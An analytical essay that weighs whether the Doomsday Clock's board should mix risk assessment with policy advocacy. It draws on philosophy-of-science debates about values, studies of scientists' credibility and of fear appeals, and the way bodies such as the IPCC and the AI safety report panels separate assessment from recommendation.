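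Neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is the right verdict on the batch for both the doctor, who needs a strict standard, and the vet, who can accept a laxer one. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is wrong for everyone who could reasonably use a laxer one. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5 percent, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about a probability. He admitted that Rudner's objection was weighty and that his own view had other difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and it looked nothing like ordinary science,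 in which textbooks print the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to them.

Rudner's objection is correct in principle but matters much less in practice. Suppose the evidence supports anything from 4 to 6 percent, and a scientist's fear of missing a danger leads her to report 6. That changes the decision only for readers whose threshold for acting is between 4 and 6 percent. The two boards in the table would act as before. If she had reported only "dangerous" or "safe", her values would have decided the matter for everyone who relied on her.

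The form of a report affects how much its writers' values matter. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by examining how scientists must report their results. An adviser limited to "low", "medium" and "high" must round her estimate up or down, and the right direction depends on whether overstating or understating the risk would be worse.

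Readers are even less able to undo the rounding in a clock setting, because the Bulletin has never said what probability the seconds stand for. Its readers also have very different stakes. Someone deciding whether to sign a petition loses a few minutes if the alarm is false, while a finance ministry deciding whether to build shelters could waste billions. Jeffrey would give both of them a probability. The Science and Security Board could do that in its written statement, but the setting itself cannot convey one. It gives everyone the same alarm, at a threshold the board has chosen but not stated.

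### Hedged findings

Betz defends the value-free ideal without requiring scientists to give a probability for everything. He thinks Rudner and Douglas describe the scientist's choice too narrowly, as if she had to declare either that a chemical causes cancer or that it does not. She can also give a range, say that an outcome is consistent with what is known, or make her finding conditional on an assumption. Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells a government which consequences of each policy she can rule out and which remain possible, and who says that she does not know how likely the possible ones are. It is then up to the government to decide how much risk to accept.

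In a later book, Douglas objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so a scientist still has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replied that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic" or "coal burns". Such claims could in theory be false, but no sensible government takes that possibility into account when making policy.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its guidance for authors distinguishes six states of knowledge and suggests what kind of statement suits each. The lowest state covers quantities that scientists hardly understand, the next covers those for which they know the direction of change but not its size, and the highest covers those for which they can give a full probability distribution.

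On this scale, the Doomsday Clock's board can at best claim to know the direction of change, but a move from 89 seconds to 85 also appears to measure the size of the change. The clock also has no position for "we cannot tell", which was in effect the National Academies committee's answer in 2023. If the board reached the same conclusion, it could only leave the hand where it was, and most readers would take that to mean nothing had changed.

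Publishing an interval, such as 70 to 100 seconds, would help a little. Readers would see how far the members disagreed about the setting, but not how likely any of them thought a catastrophe was. The board still could not hedge in Betz's sense, because that requires a definite claim and a number of seconds does not provide one.

The board does hedge in prose. In its January 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that it "remains unclear" whether the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had held back the country's nuclear ambitions or had persuaded it to pursue weapons in secret. Betz recommends this kind of sentence. But the Clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight doesn't show that doubt, and Rachel Bronson's instruction to the experts to set aside all nuance is close to the opposite of his advice.

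Hedging can, however, make a claim less useful. Nobody doubts that nuclear war is possible this century, but saying so doesn't help anyone judge whether 2026 is more dangerous than 2025. Deciding how much to hedge again requires a view about whether it is worse to say too much and perhaps mislead people, or to say too little and perhaps leave them uninformed. Betz concedes that value-free advice might do harm if officials ignored it for being too careful, though he says the critics have little evidence that officials do this. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC still needs to "translate" its claims.

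Stamenkovic (2024) observes that philosophers of science have assigned values a growing role in research. A weaker version of Betz's argument still holds. Careful hedging can remove many value judgements from an assessment, though not all, and it lets readers apply their own values to much of what remains. The clock's board loses this advantage when it turns its findings into a number.

### Choices inside a clock setting

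Even a board that knew the exact probability of every disaster would have to make further choices before it could set a clock.

Setting the Doomsday Clock requires deciding what counts as a catastrophe, which the varying descriptions of midnight leave open. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists limits the clock to destruction by technologies "of our own making", so an asteroid would not count even if it killed as many people as a nuclear war. There may be good reasons for this limit, since people can be held responsible for what they build, but those reasons do not come from physics. Betz mentions a separate objection to the value-free ideal, that some concepts describe and evaluate at the same time, but does not try to answer it. "Catastrophe" is surely one of these concepts, because nobody can say how many deaths make a catastrophe without deciding how much loss is intolerable.

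The board must also weigh one danger against another, and the weights can reverse the direction in which the hand moves. Suppose that in a single year the chance of nuclear war over the next fifty years falls from 10 to 8 percent, while the chance of a climate catastrophe rises from 10 to 14 percent. The table multiplies each chance by how bad the board thinks the event would be and adds the results:

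| How bad nuclear war is compared with the climate catastrophe | Total last year | Total this year | Direction of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 20 | 22 | Towards midnight |
| Three times as bad | 40 | 38 | Away from midnight |

The weight given to each danger depends partly on facts, such as how many people it would kill, and partly on values, such as whether deaths in 2070 matter as much as deaths next year, or whether sudden destruction is worse than slow decline with the same number of deaths. This weakens even the most defensible reading of the clock, which is that it shows the direction of change. Any sensible weights will move the hand the same way when every danger has grown, but if some have grown and others have shrunk, the direction may depend on the board's values.

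Assessors must also choose how much weight to give to unlikely but extreme outcomes. The board's 2026 statement included "mirror life", bacteria that scientists might one day build from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Such bacteria could plausibly escape the normal controls on growth and kill people, animals and plants around the world. The board gave no probability, but suppose for illustration that the chance is one in 100,000 and that all eight billion people would die. The expected number of deaths would be 80,000, close to the 100,000 expected from a 1 percent chance of a war that kills ten million.

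A board that goes by expected deaths would therefore give the two dangers similar weight. A board that ignores any chance below one in 10,000 would leave out mirror life, while one that counts the loss of all future generations, or looks only at the worst possible outcome, would put mirror life far ahead of the war. Jeffrey criticised looking only at the worst outcome, which statisticians call the minimax rule, because it treats nature as an opponent trying to do as much harm as possible. He also granted that extreme caution is sometimes wise and that nobody had explained when. Douglas takes the more ordinary view that some chances, such as that of being hit by a meteorite, are too small to be worth considering. The board has never said how small a chance must be for it to ignore a danger.

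Rudner kept objectivity as a goal for scientists, but thought it required them to be precise about which value judgements they were making, because unconscious ones would be haphazard. The board could follow this advice by stating what it counts as a catastrophe, how it weighs nuclear war against climate change and how it treats remote possibilities. Readers with other values could then see how far to adjust the Clock's setting.

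### Direct and indirect roles for values

If values are unavoidable, they need some limit, or a board could justify any setting it liked. Douglas proposes one, which she illustrates with studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In one study, researchers gave rats different doses, with fifty females at each dose. The group on the lowest dose had no significant increase in liver cancer. Low doses might be harmless, or fifty rats might be too few to reveal a rise of one percentage point. Countries whose regulators assumed that some dose was harmless allowed about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries whose regulators did not, such as the United States.

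People may get cancer if scientists wrongly assume that a harmless dose exists, and industry bears needless costs if they wrongly assume that none does. Douglas thinks scientists should weigh those harms when the evidence leaves both interpretations open. She calls this an indirect role, because the values affect only how much uncertainty to tolerate. In a direct role, a value is itself the reason for a choice, as when researchers refuse to experiment on people without their consent. A direct role is proper in choosing a method but not in deciding what the evidence supports. She writes that wanting something to be true is still a bad argument that it is true. Elliott (2011) sums up her position in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science* as allowing values of any sort to influence scientific reasoning if their role is only indirect.

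Her rule helps separate good reasons for moving the hand from bad ones. A board member who says that the evidence on missile defence is mixed, and that overlooking a real danger would be worse than exaggerating it, is using values indirectly. A member who wants to move the hand because it will help a treaty through the Senate is using them directly. Michael Rühle's complaint that the board moved the hand in 2010 to encourage a policy it liked amounts to a charge of direct use.

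Some cases are less clear, and Elliott (2013) argues in *Douglas on Values* that the distinction can be interpreted in two ways. A board member might think the danger is unchanged but want to move the hand because a louder warning could bring governments to the negotiating table. She would be neither mistaking her wishes for evidence nor guarding against an error. Her reason might be a good one if the clock were only an alarm, but the board also presents the setting as a judgement of whether the danger has grown, and the effect she hopes for is irrelevant to that judgement. The board can consider this effect when deciding how loudly to publicise a setting, but not when choosing one.

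### Why values do not bring recommendations with them

The Bulletin's defenders could still argue that, since assessments always contain values, there is no principled reason to keep recommendations out of them. Douglas (2023) rejects the general form of this argument in *The importance of values for science*, writing that the need for values in science "does not mean values can play any role whatsoever".

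A radiologist has to decide how faint a shadow on a scan to report. Her decision depends on values, because she must weigh missed cancers against needless biopsies. That doesn't mean her report should tell the patient to choose surgery over radiotherapy. That choice depends on what each treatment would do to him and on what he cares about, such as living longer or avoiding months of illness. She can't learn either from the values she used to set her reporting threshold.

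A warning about nuclear war likewise does not establish how to prevent it. If a hawk and a dove agree that the chance of war is 5 percent and that a missed warning would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, both will want the board to warn. They can still disagree about the Golden Dome because they hold different theories of deterrence or place different value on protection from a few stray missiles. To recommend a policy, the board needs premises that the warning did not require, about what each policy would achieve, what it would cost and who should bear the cost.

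The board cannot defend making policy recommendations by pointing out that no assessment is value-free. It may have other reasons for making them, such as its founders' sense of responsibility for the atomic bomb.

*What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* suggests that advisers openly add social goals as separate premises, which keeps the advice approximately value-free. For example, the board could have written that if its account of deterrence is right, a government that cares more about avoiding an arms race than about stopping a few missiles should limit its missile defences. A reader who cares more about stopping the missiles could accept that statement and still decide to build the defences.

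## Whether advocacy costs an assessor its credibility

The Bulletin's defenders can justify its recommendations by appealing to the organisation's purpose, the duties of experts or honesty, without claiming that the recommendations follow from the science. Critics reply that advocacy reduces the credibility that a warning depends on. Experiments on the credibility of scientists who take sides only partly support the critics, and none tested the Doomsday Clock.

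### The case for combining the roles

Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's founding editor, said its purpose was to preserve civilisation by "scaring men into rationality". According to a profile of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the website of Fairewinds, an American nuclear-safety group, it was founded to urge fellow scientists to help shape national and international policy, and to help the public understand what the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki meant. The first of these aims is advocacy, and it predates the clock.

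But an organization's founding purpose is no reason to believe a particular setting of the Clock. A temperance society may publish accurate figures on liver disease, but readers should trust them because of how the society collected them, not because of its mission.

The argument from duty is stronger. A structural engineer who finds a crack in a bridge would be failing the town if she reported its length but didn't say that the bridge should close. Lawrence Krauss, then chair of the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, told The New Republic in 2018 that he took part because scientists have a responsibility to alert the public.

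The engineer's advice to close the bridge is safe because everyone wants to avoid falling into the river and closing the bridge certainly prevents it. Much of the board's advice is more like advising whether to repair the bridge or run a ferry, so a duty to warn is easier to establish than a duty to recommend one remedy. Still, an expert who can see that a popular remedy would fail surely ought to say so.

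The third argument for open advocacy is that it is more honest than stealth advocacy. The board's members would have opinions about missile defence even if they never published them, and readers can allow for those opinions only if they know about them. But disclosure does not remove any influence the opinions have on the clock's setting, and a reader who learns that the board favours arms control still can't tell how much to adjust the setting to correct for it.

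Assessors also have a practical reason to recommend remedies, since people who hear only of a danger may despair. Krauss said in the same interview that the clock can offer hope because the problems are political and people could solve them. He added that the board tries to explain what would move the hand back.

### Krauss's proposal

Two years later, Krauss argued for retiring the clock in a *Wall Street Journal* article published on 23 January 2020, the day the Bulletin moved the hand to 100 seconds to midnight. A blog post, *Why Lawrence Krausse Is Wrong On The "Doomsday Clock"* (2020), quotes the article at length to rebut it.

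Krauss argued that the clock's settings had once been based on the physical dangers of nuclear weapons, such as the hydrogen bomb in 1953 and missiles with several warheads in 1974. Later settings increasingly depended on arms talks, reckless statements by leaders and the best policies for reducing carbon emissions. Those questions matter, he wrote, but scientists have no special authority on them. He noted that the people announcing the 2020 setting included a former president of Ireland, a former UN secretary-general and only one atomic scientist. He largely agreed with their recommendations. "But this is public policy, not science," he wrote, and the name "atomic scientists" gave it unearned authority.

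He proposed replacing the clock with an icon fixed at, say, five minutes to midnight, as a permanent reminder of danger. The Bulletin could then concentrate on providing accurate information about science and technology. Or it could call itself simply *The Bulletin*, "acknowledge that it is an advocacy organization", and argue for its proposals as well as it could.

The history in this argument is shaky. Rabinowitch moved the hand in 1960 and 1963 in response to better relations and a treaty, so political developments affected the setting long before Krauss joined. Krauss had also defended such settings. He co-wrote the 2017 article in The New York Times that cited Donald Trump's statements as the main reason for that year's move. A year later, in *We're as close to doomsday today*, he and Robert Rosner, then chair of the Science and Security Board, blamed the next move on failures by Trump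 and other leaders. Krauss was entitled to change his mind, and he knew the organisation from the inside, but he did not explain why using political evidence was acceptable in 2018 and a misuse of authority by 2020.

His complaint about the name is harder to answer, because the Bulletin was doing both things he wanted it to choose between. The Bulletin's *Annual Report 2019* describes it as a media organisation that informs the public, policymakers and scientists. In the January 2020 clock statement, the Bulletin's president, Rachel Bronson, asked readers to keep petitioning their leaders "to act now, and as if their lives depend upon it".

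The blogger replied that a fixed icon would lull people into thinking the danger had stopped growing, and that a publication called *The Bulletin* would attract little interest. He thought the clock's power lay in the image of a hand moving towards midnight. If he is right about the image, the Bulletin could drop "Atomic Scientists" from its name and lose little attention. A large loss would suggest that much of the attention depends on the name, which is what Krauss objected to.

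Other critics have since drawn on his article. Walt (2023), in the Fortune report *The 'Doomsday Clock' just moved 90 seconds to midnight*, quoted his description of the clock as "a publicity stunt—and a successful one". The Spectator ended an attack on the 2023 setting with his proposal and suggested a new name, "Bulletin of Progressive Professionals". Neither the magazine nor Krauss offered evidence that the public trusts the Bulletin less because of its advocacy.

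### Three claims about the cost of advocacy

"Advocacy damages credibility" can mean three things, and one can be true while the others are false.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Advocacy biases the assessor | Advocates judge the same evidence differently from comparable experts who do not campaign, and do worse when events can settle the matter |
| Advocacy lowers the audience's trust | People who see a recommendation trust the source less than people who see only the assessment |
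| Advocacy weakens the warning | People who see a recommendation do less about the danger, or take it less seriously |

Public trust in a board may not reflect its fairness, since many people may trust a badly biased board that shares their politics and distrust a scrupulously fair one whose advice they dislike. A less trusted warning can also persuade more people if it reaches a larger audience. If a plain report persuades 20 percent of the one million people who notice it, it convinces 200,000, while a dramatic appeal that persuades 5 percent of ten million convinces 500,000.

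### Whether advocates judge worse

The evidence about bias at the Bulletin is circumstantial. One piece of it dates from 1981, when the Bulletin moved the hand from seven minutes to midnight to four. The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever*, a 2023 newsletter, quotes an Associated Press story from the time. According to the story, the scientists said that the election of Ronald Reagan and a conservative Congress was not in itself a factor, but they were disturbed that several members of Congress with strong positions on arms control had lost their seats.

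The Dispatch treats this as proof that the setting was political opinion. The setting could also be a reasonable assessment, since a treaty needs Senate votes, and if treaties reduce the danger, losing those votes increases it. Both explanations predict the same setting. A board that believes its recommendations would make the world safer will count each political defeat for them as an increase in danger, and it may never face a case that forces it to separate its political opinion from its assessment.

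It is also uncertain whether advocacy shapes an expert's assessment or results from it. A lung specialist may campaign against smoking because of what she has seen in her patients. Finding that the board's members favour arms control and also judge missile defence dangerous does not show which opinion came first. A better test would compare experts' dated forecasts from before and after they joined a campaign, or have two panels with different politics judge the same evidence, but nobody has done either for the clock.

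### Whether audiences trust advocates less

Researchers have studied trust more directly by showing people randomly assigned messages and asking what they think of the source. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, did this with 1,235 American adults. Each participant read one of six versions of a social media post by an invented climate scientist, ranging from a purely informational statement to an endorsement of a specific policy.

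The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six versions, including one in which he recommended limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It was lower only when he called for building more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the versions.

Only the endorsement of nuclear power hurt the climate scientist's credibility, which suggests that people reacted to the policy itself rather than to his recommending one. Perhaps they disliked nuclear power or did not expect a climate scientist to favour it. If the same is true of the Bulletin, its advice on arms control would damage its credibility mainly among readers who do not already agree with it.

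The result is less reassuring than it looks. Each of the six versions had only about 206 participants. By the usual statistical standards, comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of at least about 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), so a smaller loss of trust could easily have gone undetected. Participants also saw a single post by a man they had never heard of, while the Bulletin has published recommendations for decades. If each year's announcement reduced the remaining trust in the Bulletin by 2 percent, the experiment would probably not detect the effect, but a third of the trust would be gone after twenty years.

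In *Political endorsement by* Nature *and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) found that Donald Trump's supporters trusted the scientific journal *Nature* much less if they were told it had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Zhang randomly chose which of 4,260 American participants to tell about the endorsement. Trump supporters who were told were also substantially less likely to ask for *Nature*'s articles on how well vaccines worked when Zhang offered them, and they trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, if at all, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

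Requests for articles are better evidence than answers to a question about trust, because participants who didn't request them turned down information they could have had. *Nature* seems to have lost readers among Trump's supporters by making the endorsement, and gained almost nothing.

An election endorsement still differs from advice on missile defence because it takes sides between two people, and readers know which one they support. The board comes closest to an endorsement when it names a politician, as in its 2026 appeal to Congress about Trump's energy policy. A request that both nuclear powers resume talks is closer to the statements in the 2017 experiment. The board could probably lower the risk to its credibility by criticising policies without naming the politicians behind them, although no study has compared the two approaches in a clock announcement.

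The largest survey suggests that most people do not object to scientists in politics as such. Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a 1-to-5 scale. Fifty-two percent of respondents thought scientists should be more involved in making policy, and only 23 percent thought scientists should not actively advocate specific policies.

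These are opinions about scientists in general. People may welcome scientific advocacy when they imagine causes they support, then resent it when they disagree with the cause, as the Trump supporters in Zhang's study apparently did. The survey also did not randomly expose anyone to advocacy, so it cannot show how advocacy affects trust. The Science and Security Board includes former officials and a former governor, whom respondents may not have had in mind when they answered questions about scientists.

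### Fear, hope and action

Contrary to the third claim, advocacy may strengthen a warning rather than weaken it. Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, suggests that a warning works better when it also tells people what they can do.

The dispute over frightening people about the bomb is nearly as old as the Bulletin. Before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb, four atomic scientists predicted that radiation could kill the whole human race. David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, answered them in a New York speech reported in TIME's *Cult of Doom*. He asked whether such predictions would scare Soviet rulers, and said that men frightened by words do not become iron rulers. He thought the predictions mainly produced "a growing sense of confusion and helplessness among our own people".

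The Bulletin later published a similar criticism of the antinuclear movement in *Scared stiff* (1986), which reviewed the research to that date. The article opened with activists' doubts about the "bombing run", a speech describing in detail what a warhead would do to the listeners' own town. Jane Wales, who ran Physicians for Social Responsibility, said her group knew the speech was no longer useful when a listener interrupted to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

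A 1953 study persuaded psychologists that too much fear backfires. Ninth-grade pupils who heard an alarming lecture about oral cancer and other consequences of neglecting their teeth responded less well than pupils who heard a mild one. Later studies mostly failed to support that conclusion. By 1986 two reviews had concluded that stronger appeals produce more change. One of them also found that frightening an audience is harder than it seems, with a correlation of only 0.36 between the fear in a message and the fear people felt.

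The 1986 article doubted that these findings applied to nuclear war, because most of the studies tried to worry people who did not care enough about smoking or seat belts. A graphic account of house fires may persuade someone to buy a smoke alarm, but it may only deepen the denial of someone who refuses to admit that their house is already burning. The article suggested that many Americans were in this state of denial, which the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called "psychic numbing". It predicted that frightening speeches would revive committed activists and startle the indifferent but drive the numb further away. It called this prediction a "wager" because researchers had, for good ethical reasons, run almost no experiments on terrified people.

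Newer evidence supports the reviews. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 papers and found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 of a standard deviation, which would put the average person who had seen an appeal ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. They found no circumstances in which the appeals backfired. Appeals worked better when they told people that they could take the recommended action and that it would help, and when the action only had to be done once.

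A hopeful message seems to matter for political action as well. In a 1983 study that the 1986 article describes, antinuclear activists thought nuclear war more likely than the general public did, but they also thought it more preventable and were more confident that citizens could make the difference. This is a correlation, so activism may have produced the confidence. The article's other example is the campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze, which drew millions of new activists in 1982 by offering a goal that seemed achievable. By 1985 many of them no longer believed in it, and some had stopped taking part.

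The article also cites two researchers, Kenneth Beck and Arthur Frankel, who held that people act on a health risk if they believe that the danger is real, that the proposed remedy would reduce it and that they can carry the remedy out. A clock setting addresses the first belief. The board's recommendations address the second, so removing them to protect its reputation could make the warning less useful. The announcements are weakest on the third, because most of the 2026 recommendations are for governments. An American reader can vote or write to a senator but has little reason to think that it will matter much.

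### Repeated alarms

The studies of fear appeals mostly tested a single message, but the Bulletin issues a warning every January, and every setting since 2018 has been two minutes to midnight or less. Krauss wrote in 2020 that a clock that stays this close to midnight for so long "strikes many as crying wolf". The Dispatch compares the clock to a mechanic who says a car is minutes from stalling, only for it to run for another 76 years.

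Research on tornado warnings gives some evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings had proved false. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 percent more people where that share was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal.

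No outcome can prove a Doomsday Clock setting wrong, whereas residents know the morning after a tornado warning whether a tornado came. People have to decide for themselves whether the board that sets the clock raises false alarms, and their answer depends on how they count its warnings.

Suppose a reader thinks the board is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. She believes a careful board would set the clock at two minutes or less in half of all years, and an alarmist board would do so every year. If each year were independent evidence, each such setting would double the odds that the board is alarmist, and the nine settings from 2018 to 2026 would raise them to 512 to 1. But arsenals and greenhouse gases persist from one year to the next, so a careful board that saw great danger in 2018 would probably see it again in 2019. If the danger never went away, the nine settings together are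 no stronger evidence than one, and the odds are 2 to 1.

The true figure is somewhere between those. The board could help such readers by saying in advance what would make it move the hand back, and by how much. That would give them some reason to think the board could give a different answer.

### Evidence about the clock itself

No published study appears to isolate the Doomsday Clock's effect on what people believe or do. In a 2022 essay for the Bulletin's own magazine, Vaidyanathan asked the organisation to study the clock's effect on public perceptions more systematically. As a reason for urgency, he mentioned that Adam Mount, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, had said he had written to people with suicidal thoughts who believed nuclear war was imminent. This account does not connect that serious harm to the clock.

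The announcement gets attention. The Dispatch lists headlines about the 2023 setting from CNN, NPR, the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and ABC News, and describes the clock as possibly the most successful "pseudo-event" since the invention of radio, using the historian Daniel Boorstin's word for an event staged so that the media will report it. Coverage indicates how many people might have heard the warning, but it doesn't show that the warning changed a vote or a policy.

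Some journalists have tired of the Clock's annual announcements. 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) describes feeling "numb and cynical" after a decade of watching them. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) expresses weariness with five decades of warnings and treats them as a political performance. This fatigue fits the idea of psychic numbing, but these are only two journalists, and the second objects to the Bulletin's politics in any case.

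The Dispatch also argues that the 2023 warning did harm by helping Russia, whose leaders wanted Western voters to fear a nuclear war over Ukraine. It notes that the Kremlin responded very seriously to the announcement. Lilienthal had a similar worry, that the alarm frightens the wrong people. But the Kremlin's reaction does not show that the announcement reduced support for arming Ukraine, which is the evidence needed to confirm the harm.

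The clock is difficult to study because the Bulletin announces one setting to everyone at once, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. The Bulletin also tends to move the hand after a bad year. If surveys show more fear of nuclear war in 2023 than in 2021, the invasion of Ukraine could explain the whole difference. A study of share prices around the announcement would have a similar problem, since investors already know about the events the board cites.

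Two kinds of study could help separate the effect of a Clock announcement from the effect of world events. A polling company already interviewing people in the week of an announcement could compare answers from the day before and the day after, when world events would be much the same. An experimenter could also give people different versions of the same written statement, with or without a clock time and with or without recommendations, and later check whether they had remembered it, believed it or written to anyone. Adding a version signed by a "Bulletin of the Political Scientists", a name The Dispatch invented as a joke, would test Krauss's complaint about borrowed authority.

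Even those studies would measure only the effect of one announcement. They could not show how almost eighty years of clock settings have affected the Bulletin's reputation, or whether governments would have signed fewer treaties without the clock.

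## How other scientific bodies keep assessment and advice apart

Like the Bulletin, other organisations have experts who describe a danger to the people who must decide what to do about it. Some scientific bodies separate assessment from advice within one organisation, some forbid their experts to recommend policies, and at least one publisher has outsiders make the judgements. Each arrangement helps, but none stops the people who commission an assessment, or the experts who present it, from letting a policy preference influence it.

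### The Red Book's two tasks

In the 1970s, US agencies began regulating chemicals that might cause cancer, often on thin evidence, and companies and campaigners fought over the results. Congress asked for a study of whether someone other than the regulators should assess the risks, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Its committee included a trade union's health director and a chemical company's medical expert.

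The committee distinguished risk assessment, which uses the known facts to work out the health effects of a hazard, from risk management, which weighs the possible responses and picks one. An assessment can have up to four steps. For a solvent used in factories, they would be:

1. Hazard identification: does the solvent cause cancer at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how much does each dose raise the chance of cancer?
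3. Exposure assessment: how much of it do workers breathe, and how many workers are there?
4. Risk characterisation: how large is the overall risk, and how uncertain is the estimate?

If the solvent causes one extra cancer for every 10,000 workers who breathe it, and 200,000 workers do, the assessors would report about 20 extra cancers. The managers would then decide whether preventing them is worth the cost of a ban.

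The committee acknowledged that risk assessment also involves policy choices. Data are incomplete at every step, so assessors have to choose what to assume. In the dioxin experiments, for example, fifty rats could not show whether low doses were harmless. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the wider economic and social choices of risk management. It wanted agencies to write down the basis for each choice, follow common guidelines and submit major assessments to independent scientific review.

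It rejected the more drastic remedy of moving the assessors into a separate organisation. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, had proposed an independent science panel, and a bill in Congress had a similar aim. The committee agreed that regulators should distinguish the two tasks clearly, but gave several reasons for leaving the assessors where they were:

- The basic problem was a lack of data, which a new organisation would not supply.
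- Assessment is only one element in a regulatory decision, so even much better assessments would not end the controversy.
- Assessors and managers need to talk to each other, since managers know which questions they have to answer and by when.
- A reorganisation would disrupt work already under way, for uncertain benefits.

The committee compared agencies with different structures and found that no structure was clearly better. It acknowledged that the comparison was difficult because the agencies differed in many other ways, so its evidence does not show that separation fails. The European Union later chose separation for food safety. Since 2002 the European Food Safety Authority has assessed the risks, while the European Commission and national governments decide what to allow.

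The conceptual distinction leaves much unsettled, as the case of formaldehyde shows. In 1982 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned formaldehyde foam insulation in homes, while the Environmental Protection Agency declined to give the chemical priority as a cancer risk. Both agencies knew of an experiment in which rats that breathed formaldehyde developed nasal cancers. Written assessments of the kind the committee wanted would have let outsiders see whether the agencies disagreed about what the rat results implied for people or about how much risk people should have to accept, but would not have made the agencies agree.

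The clock's board has the same difficulty with missile defence. It uses a theory of deterrence to answer questions that measurements do not settle, as a chemical regulator uses a dose-response model. The Red Book's committee would let the board use the theory if it named the alternatives and explained its choice.

### The climate panel's line-by-line approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change goes further than the Red Book by barring recommendations from its reports altogether. The reports are meant to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, so authors may describe what would follow from each option but may not tell governments which to choose.

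The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change writes conditional statements. Its 2018 report on 1.5 degrees of warming found that in scenarios with little or no overshoot of that limit, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Many campaigners turned this into a demand that the world halve its emissions by 2030. That demand also assumes that governments ought to hold warming to 1.5 degrees, a judgment the panel left to the governments that had adopted the goal in Paris in 2015.

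Governments also approve the wording of the summary that most officials read. Scientists draft a long report and a short summary for policymakers, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. Delegates from the member governments then meet for several days to go through the summary line by line, and they must reach consensus on each sentence. The scientists attend and can reject any change that the long report does not support. Governments accept the long report as a whole, without line-by-line approval.

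Requiring governments to approve a text makes it harder for them to disown it later. If a delegation from an oil-exporting country has agreed to a sentence about the causes of warming, it will find it hard to dispute that sentence at the next climate negotiation. No government has approved the Doomsday Clock statement, so any government can dismiss it.

The drawback is that delegates can remove true statements. At the 2014 meeting in Berlin on how to reduce emissions, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because rich and poor countries were then negotiating over who should cut most. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had cut about three-quarters of the summary's section on that subject. The fuller analysis remained in the long report, where far fewer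 officials would see it.

The scientists in the room guard well against false statements but poorly against omissions, because an author can show delegates that a sentence contradicts chapter 13 but cannot force them to keep one that agrees with it. Requiring consensus among so many governments makes omissions more likely. If each of 195 governments had an independent 1 percent chance of blocking any given sentence, only 14 percent of sentences would survive. In practice, delegates usually bargain over the wording instead of blocking a sentence, so many more survive, though often in a weaker form.

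### Two mandates for artificial intelligence

Governments have set up two bodies to do similar work on AI, and both have a rule against prescribing policy. Countries attending the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the first, the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The report "does not make specific policy recommendations", according to *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated June 2026), a web page by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

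Governments have less control over *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) than over the climate summaries. The report says that 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts had "full discretion" over the content. The report therefore avoids deletions like those made in Berlin, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it.

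The word "specific" in the Australian description is open to wide interpretation. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a news item from a sustainable development institute, describes the same report as calling for stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content and institutions able to respond to new threats. Scientists can say that such measures would make societies more resilient without saying that anyone should pay for them. A journalist summarising the measures can easily turn them into a call for action, as IISD's headline does with the words "Recommends Solutions".

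The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has forty members from all regions of the world. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" to document where scientists agree and disagree, while remaining "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This wording is almost the same as the climate panel's rule.

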